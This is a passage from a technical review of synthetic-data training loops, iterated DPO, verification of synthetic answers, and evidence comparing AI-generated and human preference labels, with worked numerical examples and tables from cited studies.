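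Bounded error can still be higher than the error from real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the results on accumulation, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

Many proofs that model collapse can be avoided assume that developers can tell real data from synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, drop that assumption. In their bell-curve model, each new batch mixes real and generated numbers, and the model is fitted without distinguishing between them. If the data accumulate, the estimates eventually converge to the true values with any fixed share of real numbers. This holds even if the share shrinks towards zero, provided it does so slowly enough.

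Convergence can take a long time, however. When at least half of each batch is real, the squared error of the mean falls about tenfold for every tenfold increase in the number of rounds. Convergence is slower when more than half is synthetic. By the paper's equations, if 90% is synthetic, the number of rounds must increase about 100,000-fold to reduce the error tenfold.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined a Llama 3 model's mathematical skills after instruction tuning on accumulated synthetic data. Skills that were already strong could improve further while weak ones got worse, and an average score may hide this change.

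Lambert argues that, in practice, collapse mostly occurs when models train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output. He thinks that using real data and varied teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly for quality largely prevent it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports him on sudden failure but is less informative about the slow loss of rare knowledge and styles.

### What selection adds

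Preference training differs from these experiments because something chooses between the outputs, and that choice can add information that the model's own text lacks. If a student model solves a problem half the time, training it only on the solutions that match an answer key can make it more reliable without any text from a better model.

Suppose the student writes two answers to each question, a judge keeps one, and the next student reproduces the kept answers in the same proportions. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers and $a$ the chance that the judge picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct. The share in the next round is

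$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)a$$

| Judge's accuracy on mixed pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 65% | 79% | 89% |
| 40% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 35% |

One judge can produce both rows if it is right 80% of the time on most subjects but only 40% of the time on a subject where it repeats a popular misconception. Repeated training would then raise the student's average score while making the student less accurate on that subject with each round.

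Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this kind of loop in general. A model produces several samples, a judge picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and the next model trains only on the winners. When the judge chooses among very many samples, the model after $t$ rounds is

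$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

The result after $t$ rounds is the optimal solution for RLHF with $\beta=1/t$, so ten rounds are equivalent to $\beta=0.1$, a common setting in DPO. Each round selects only mildly, but many rounds gradually produce the narrowing that a small $\beta$ can cause in a single round of preference training.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of $e^r$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^r$. As the model concentrates on the highest-reward outputs, the variance disappears and the gains stop.

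They tested the theory with an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures. In each round it generated 50,000 images, of which the selection kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the model eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the classes still became more unequal over time, because that confidence was higher for some classes than for others. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

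Real data helps less when the judge is hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from malicious selection. Image quality hardly suffered, so a check on quality alone would have missed the problem. Well-meant selection can also have a weaker or even opposite effect when several models train on one another's output, according to earlier work described in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026).

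### Iterated DPO and self-rewarding models

In iterated DPO, the current student writes new answers, a judge labels the winner and loser in each pair, DPO trains the student on those pairs, and the cycle repeats. In the studies of curated data above, models trained only on the winners, whereas DPO also pushes the student away from the losers.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model being trained judge its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer three times. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected one.

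On AlpacaEval 2, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% after fine-tuning to 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. Its grading also came to agree more closely with human rankings. But it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mostly helped it use what it already knew. They expect the gains to level off in real use.

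*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a method that uses DPO's log-ratios as the reward for the next round of training. Results got worse in the third round, both with this method and with a version that used a language-model judge. All rounds used the same prompts, and the paper suggests that new prompts might help.

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) reports that iterated DPO tends to stall whether people or models supply the labels. As a student improves, it solves more of the training problems on every attempt but still never solves the hardest ones, so fewer problems yield both a correct answer to prefer and an incorrect one to reject. A student given new problems between rounds kept improving for five rounds.

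Scores can also keep rising because answers get longer rather than better. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that without a length penalty, answers grew to nearly three times the length of GPT-4's by the third round. The raw win rate rose quickly, but the length-corrected win rate was only 12%. Adding a length penalty to the loss prevented most of the growth in length.

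Answers can also become less varied, as happened when Lanchantin and colleagues had a student keep writing new answers during DPO. The animal preferences that Magistrali and colleagues transferred through labels grew weaker in the second round of DPO, so hidden signals don't necessarily build up in the same way.

A fixed judge also limits repeated training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, which trains the model's judging along with its answering, because a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and invites reward hacking. But if the student and the judge are the same model, even an improved judge may share the student's misconceptions, with no other source to correct them.

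### Checking the data

Verification means testing each synthetic answer before training on it, for example with an answer key, a program that runs the code, or a separate model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training on verified data in linear regression. Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the student converges to the verifier's knowledge.

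For example, suppose the verifier's estimate of some quantity is 2 units too high, and each round halves the distance between the student's estimate and the verifier's. A student that starts 10 units too high moves to 6, 4 and 3, and ends at 2. A student that starts only 1 unit too high moves to 1.5 and then 1.75, and also ends at 2. The same verifier therefore makes the poor student more accurate and the good one less accurate. More synthetic data removes random noise but not the verifier's error.

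This matches the paper's results. A mildly biased verifier helps at first because it filters out noise, but the student's performance later levels off or falls. A strongly biased verifier makes the student worse.

Mathematics and programming therefore suit repeated training better than chat does, because an answer key or a good set of tests is close to an unbiased verifier of the final result. But the student also learns from parts of the answer that these checks don't cover. A correct solution can contain poor reasoning or an irritating stock phrase and still pass every time.

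### When the student catches up

A training loop that labels answers by which model wrote them has no verifier, so it depends on one model being better than the other. When the teacher's answers are preferred and the student's are rejected, each successful round improves the student's answers and narrows the quality gap.

Suppose GPT-4o grades a teacher's answers one point higher than the student's on average, and each round halves this gap. Suppose also that the grades for individual answers vary around each model's average with a standard deviation of half a point. The table shows how often the teacher's answer is actually better.

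| Round | Teacher's average lead | Labels that favour the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 57% |

By the fourth round, 43% of the labels are wrong. The teacher's style may still identify its answer in nearly every pair, in which case style predicts the label far better than quality does. If the student has also picked up the style, the two models' answers look alike and the updates cancel out on average. The Olmo 3 developers had a similar lack of contrast when all the models generating their answers were good, and they had to add weak ones.

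Making the trained student the next teacher doesn't solve this. If the student's previous version writes the rejected answers, the gap in quality is only as large as the last round's gain. Using the same weak model for the rejected answers in every round would preserve that gap, but the gap in habits could grow. For example, if the teacher uses lists in 80% of its answers and the weak model in 30%, DPO may produce a student that uses them in 95%. As the next teacher, that student would pass on an even stronger preference for lists.

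If two fixed outside models generate the preference pairs, the gap between preferred and rejected answers doesn't shrink as the student improves, because the student's progress doesn't change the data. For the same reason, repeating the training adds no new information.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested a loop with a fixed teacher in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They always labelled the ChatGPT-written answers in an existing dataset as preferred over the student's latest answers. Benchmark scores rose over four rounds, but by less each time, and their theory predicts that training stops once the student's answers match the dataset's.

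Nobody appears to have trained models for several generations on preference labels based only on which model wrote each answer, with each trained student serving as the next teacher. The multi-round studies of iterated DPO and self-rewarding models instead used a judge or test cases to choose between the student's own answers. They therefore don't show how long such a loop would keep improving its students or which habits it would amplify.

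## AI feedback compared with human feedback

The claim that AI feedback is as good as human feedback can mean that AI labels agree with people's labels, that models trained on AI labels perform as well as models trained on human labels, or that some grader rates them as highly. One of these can be true when another is false. A judge model can agree with people on most pairs and still train a student model to write needlessly long answers, if the judge's mistakes all favour length. A student can also get high scores from a grader in the judge's own model family without performing as well as a model trained on human labels.

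### How much agreement is possible

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for generating Chinese preference data. For the paper, three PhD students and six language models compared the two answers in each of 300 pairs. The table shows how often two annotators agreed.

| Annotators | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
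| Two people | 76.7% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| A person and a model | 74.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Two models | 89.6% | 92.7% | 96.0% |

On average, the models agreed with the people more often than the people agreed with one another. Suppose a majority share $q$ of people prefer one answer. Two random people then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person with probability $q$. If 80% prefer one answer, two people agree 68% of the time and this judge agrees with a person 80% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge can reach on such a pair.

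The ceiling for a whole dataset depends on how the disagreement is spread. If two people agree on a share $h$ of the pairs, the best possible judge agrees with a random person on at least $h$ and at most

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2h-1}}{2}$$

Ignoring ties, which the annotators could also choose, an $h$ of 78.4% puts the ceiling between 78% and 88%, so the models' average of 83% may already be close to it. Jin and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found 60% to 75% agreement between people. At those rates, the ceiling's upper limit is 72% to 85%. A model's rate of agreement with people therefore means little without the rate between people on the same pairs.

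High agreement between two models is even weaker evidence that their judgments match a person's preferences. Suppose two judges each disagree with a person on 17% of pairs and with each other on 7%. Because each pair has only two options, both judges disagree with the person on (17 + 17 − 7)/2, or 13.5%, of the pairs. If their disagreements with the person were independent, this would be about 3%. Checking one judge against the other would therefore reveal few of its disagreements with the person.

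### Training comparisons before 2025

The best-known direct comparison used models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 Large relabel pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each one to train a much smaller PaLM 2 student. People compared the two students' answers without knowing which student came from which set of labels.

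| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences in this table between the two kinds of feedback was statistically significant. On a separate test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback and 64% before either.

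The use of human graders makes this experiment stronger evidence than most later comparisons. However, its AI labels were not independent of human ones, because Lee and colleagues tested labelling prompts against human preferences and used the best one for each task. They also kept the AI judge's uncertainty, so a label could be 60/40, and averaged its judgements after showing it the answers in both orders. The experiment therefore compared a carefully tuned judge with ordinary human labels.

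*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two did not improve on human labels alone, though the paper suggests that other ways of combining them might. Labels from a judge the same size as the student still helped. On summaries, people preferred the student trained on them to the SFT model 68% of the time. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which labels from a 125-million-parameter model trained students of up to 13 billion parameters about as well as human labels, or better.

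*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the preference labels caused such gains. Open recipes at the time often used GPT-3.5 to write the SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 to label the preference pairs, so any improvement might have come simply from using GPT-4.

To test this, they trained several open models on the same prompts in different ways. One version used SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. Another used 10% of the prompts for SFT on those answers and the rest for DPO, with GPT-4 choosing between GPT-3.5's answer and the student model's own. A third used only SFT, but on GPT-4's answers.

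AI feedback generally raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat AI feedback for every base model, and the result was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's labels after SFT on its answers brought no significant further gain.

The same model labelled the pairs and graded the results, using the same prompt for both. This should have helped the students trained on its labels, although it may also have favoured students that imitated its answers. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback, because people find comparing answers easier than writing them. Their conclusion also doesn't apply to every later student, since Geng and colleagues and the Olmo 3 developers found that preference pairs could still help students that had stopped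 benefiting from imitation.

### Human checks on AI labels

More recent work combines human and AI feedback. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million public preference pairs and built a process for deciding which labels to trust.

1. People label a small set of pairs. They may use search engines and language models, but have to make the final decision themselves.
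2. For each new pair, the system finds similar pairs with human labels and shows them to several language models as examples. The models then vote on the label.
3. A reward model trains on these labels. The next round collects more pairs like the ones it gets wrong.
4. After eight rounds, reward models and language models sort the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human help.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on this for about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. Together they usually labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, which comes to roughly 100,000 labels, compared with the 26 million pairs the process kept.

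Liu and colleagues later relabelled the human-checked pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original human ones.

| Source of new labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

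The first column covers pairs with uncontroversial labels, and the second covers pairs on which people might reasonably differ. Both measure agreement with the original annotators, not with the general public or an answer key. Those annotators had language models and detailed guidelines, which gives an advantage to methods that use the same aids. Unaided people's 81% agreement doesn't mean they were wrong about the other 19%.

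Tests on reward models show more clearly what the human work added. In one round of the process, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the full method scored 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a version without human guidance. Human annotation helped more when annotators had more information and tools. In a separate test, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had a description of what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 with the full protocol and its tools.

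Better AI judges may reduce the need for human feedback. When Liu and colleagues combined the votes of all the language models they had used, the ensemble averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as their 8-billion-parameter reward model. The ensemble scored higher than the reward model on correctness (89.6 against 83.4) but lower on predicting people's votes on Chatbot Arena (75.7 against 77.3). Liu and colleagues could not afford to label data on a large scale with the latest reasoning models.

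### The choice of test

The same study used one method to train a separate reward model on each of many existing datasets. The results for four of these datasets show how much the comparison between human and AI labels depends on the test.

| Training data | Labels from | Predicting human votes | Picking correct answers | Resisting style differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (100,000 comparisons) | Users | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 |
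| HelpSteer3 | Human annotators | 65.5 | 59.6 | 70.4 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B mixture | GPT-4o | 63.9 | 61.4 | 71.1 |

Users' votes were the best data for predicting other users' votes, partly because the test uses votes from the same website. They were the worst data for judging content when the less accurate answer had the more attractive style. The datasets also have different prompts and answers, so the labels can't explain all the differences in results. Still, a developer would choose human labels after using only the first test and AI labels after using only the last two.

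### Debiased DPO

The Skywork method uses human labels to decide which AI labels to keep or change. Debiased DPO, from Xia and colleagues, keeps the AI labels unchanged and corrects the training loss instead. People and the AI judge label the same small sample of pairs, and the difference between the losses computed from their labels gives an estimate of the judge's bias.

$$\hat{\mathcal L}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI set}}\ell(\hat z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{\text{human set}}w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big]$$

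Here $\hat z_i$ is the judge's label for a pair, $z_i$ is the person's label, and $\ell$ is the DPO loss under that label. The large set has $N$ pairs and the human-labelled set has $n$. The weight $w_i$ corrects for differences in how the two sets of answers arose and equals 1 if the human set is a random sample of the same kind of pairs.

The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, let $m$ be the student's margin in favour of the answer the person chose. The bracket is then

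$$-\log\sigma(-m)+\log\sigma(m)=m$$

Each disagreement therefore adds a push towards the person's choice.

In the earlier example, people preferred the shorter answer in 60% of pairs, but a judge biased towards longer answers chose it in 40%. If length is all the student can learn, the slope of the loss on the judge's labels is $\sigma(m)-0.4$, which is zero at a margin $m$ of −0.41. The judge and the people disagree on 20% of pairs, so the correction subtracts $0.2m$ from the loss. The slope becomes $\sigma(m)-0.6$, which is zero at +0.41, the margin that human labels would have given.

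The human sample limits how precise the correction can be. Suppose people label 500 pairs and the judge labels another 10,000. The table shows the standard error (the typical sampling error) of the estimated share of pairs in which people prefer the shorter answer.

| Method and judge | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels, no judge | 2.2 points |
| Corrected judge that wrongly favours length in 5% of pairs | 1.1 points |
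| Corrected judge that wrongly favours length in 20% of pairs | 1.9 points |
| Corrected judge that reverses 40% of labels at random | 2.8 points |

An accurate judge makes the human labels more useful, but if the judge is very poor, it would be better to use the human labels alone. Similarly, in the paper's theory, the error due to the limited human sample grows with the square root of the judge's disagreement rate.

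The method rests on several assumptions.

- The human labels express the preferences the student is meant to learn.
- Any kind of answer in the AI-labelled set could also have appeared in the human-labelled set. Otherwise no weight can make up for its absence.
- The Bradley–Terry formula describes the preferences, and the rewards are bounded. In ordinary DPO, the push from a pair fades as its margin grows, but the push from a disagreement here does not. Without a bound, a student could lower the loss indefinitely by memorising those pairs.

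Xia and colleagues mostly simulated the judge by reversing 40% of the labels in a dataset at random, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. The table shows win rates against the SFT model for film reviews and against the dataset's own answers for the other tasks.

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
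| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO closed about 90% of the gap to training on true labels for summaries and for dialogue with random reversals, but random reversals are easier errors to handle. The last row is more realistic because the wrong labels come from a small Qwen3 model, and the method closed about 60% of the gap there. In that test, a larger Qwen3 model both stood in for the human labellers and graded the results, and models produced the scores in the other rows too.

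The comparisons for debiased DPO show that correcting the AI labels is better than mixing them in unchanged. They also omit a student trained only on the human-labelled 20%, so they don't show whether using the AI labels is better than discarding them.

The formula does not require the non-human labels to come from a judge. A developer could instead label the stronger model's answer as preferred in every pair, have people compare the answers in a few hundred of those pairs, and correct for the cases in which they prefer the weaker model's answer. The pairs that people compare would have to come from the same prompts and the same two models as the rest of the data.

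### Which pairs to send to people

A developer with a limited budget also has to decide which pairs people should label. In the Skywork agreement table, replacing a model's label with an unaided person's adds 6 percentage points of agreement on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Suppose a dataset has 750 objective and 250 subjective pairs, and the developer can pay for 250 human labels. Using them all on subjective pairs would add about 33 matching labels, compared with 15 if they were all used on objective pairs.

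Liu and colleagues told annotators to start with objective, uncontroversial pairs and to discard any pair they could not decide on. Many of the other pairs had no clear winner, for instance when both answers only asked the user to clarify a vague question. In early trials, reward models trained on contradictory preferences tended to learn surface features such as formatting. A rule for routing pairs therefore has to distinguish pairs where people have a clear preference that the judge misses from pairs where people have no settled preference.

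### Questions with and without a checkable answer

The choice between human and model feedback matters less for mathematics and code, because a program or an answer key can often determine the label. Without either, Liu and colleagues consider language models more efficient and reliable than their human annotators, who were not experts in every kind of problem. Model judges have also improved quickly on such tasks. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from a pair, random guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 59.5% on coding and 50.6% on knowledge questions. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 100% on coding and 67.5% on knowledge, so factual knowledge remained much harder to judge than code.

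Matters of taste have no correct answers to check against, and different ways of asking people can give different results. Zhang and colleagues had four language models rank real answers to the same question on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The average correlation between the models' rankings and the rankings by votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, where zero means no relation.

They also trained a simple predictor on answers that models had written to be more or less engaging. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the intended order of other AI-written answers, but −0.07 with votes on real answers. The models' more engaging answers differed from their less engaging ones in consistent ways, but those differences were unrelated to which real answers got votes.

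When 100 people compared AI-written answers with human-written ones, they preferred the AI-written answer in 60.4% of 134 comparisons, though they thought it seemed more human in only 6.7%. Votes on a website may depend on humour, timing or the habits of a community, while a reader choosing between two texts may care more about clarity. Both are human preferences, so a developer who wants to match "human preference" has to decide which to use.

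Cultural questions also raise the problem of whose preference counts. Suppose 70% of annotators come from a group that prefers a direct answer and 30% from a group that prefers a more deferential one. A judge that always chooses the direct answer agrees with 70% of the labels, which is close to the agreement between people in many studies, but it never chooses the answer the second group prefers. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people won't fix this.

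The studies above offer little guidance on this. The Chinese agreement figures come from three students with research interests in computer science, and more than 95% of the Skywork pairs are in English. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines for annotators may miss minority preferences. Reporting agreement separately for each group would at least show any differences between groups.

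Questions that need expert knowledge may have a right answer, but an ordinary annotator can't recognise it and may choose whichever answer sounds more confident. For these questions, Liu and colleagues regard language models with search tools as the only practical choice for a developer who can't pay experts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose asking the people who wrote the prompts. ChatGPT already shows some users two answers and asks which they prefer. Users know what they wanted, but nobody checks whether they read the answers before clicking. Cai and Li therefore take the two answers from models of different strength and model user $j$'s chance of preferring the stronger one as

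$$\tfrac12+\eta_j\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the rate at which careful users prefer the stronger model, and $\eta_j$ runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. If $\mu$ is 70%, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time gets an attentiveness of 0.5. The method keeps labels only from users who seem attentive enough.

Strong-over-weak data usually relies on which model wrote each answer to decide which is better. Here the user decides that, and authorship helps to decide whose labels to trust. But the basic version uses the same $\mu$ for everyone, so it can't distinguish a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style from a careless one. The filter could therefore remove labels that reflect unusual tastes along with random clicks. Users are also poor judges of facts they had to ask about, and may reward an answer for agreeing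 with them.

### The case for each source

Human labels are noisy as well as expensive, which strengthens the case for AI feedback. Some of the errors in human labels are systematic. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the familiar biases towards flattery and length, as well as prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has too much influence on the choice. Written instructions for annotators often don't cover these biases.

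The case for human feedback is that the labels are supposed to represent people's preferences. An AI judge can only approximate those preferences, and without some human labels nobody can tell how well. Judges also share many of their errors, so adding more judges may not help. Liu and colleagues did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic labelling, and debiased DPO requires a trustworthy human sample.

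Human and AI feedback also overlap. AI judges are trained partly on human preferences, and the Skywork annotators used language models to reach their decisions, so a dataset described as human-labelled may contain a good deal of AI judgement.

Outside researchers have little data for comparing AI feedback with human feedback. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human-labelled sets for training models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Many new projects therefore use AI feedback because they have no practical alternative, not because they have compared the two. Repeating the 2023 comparison with current models would require human and AI labels for the same pairs, and human graders who took no part in the labelling.
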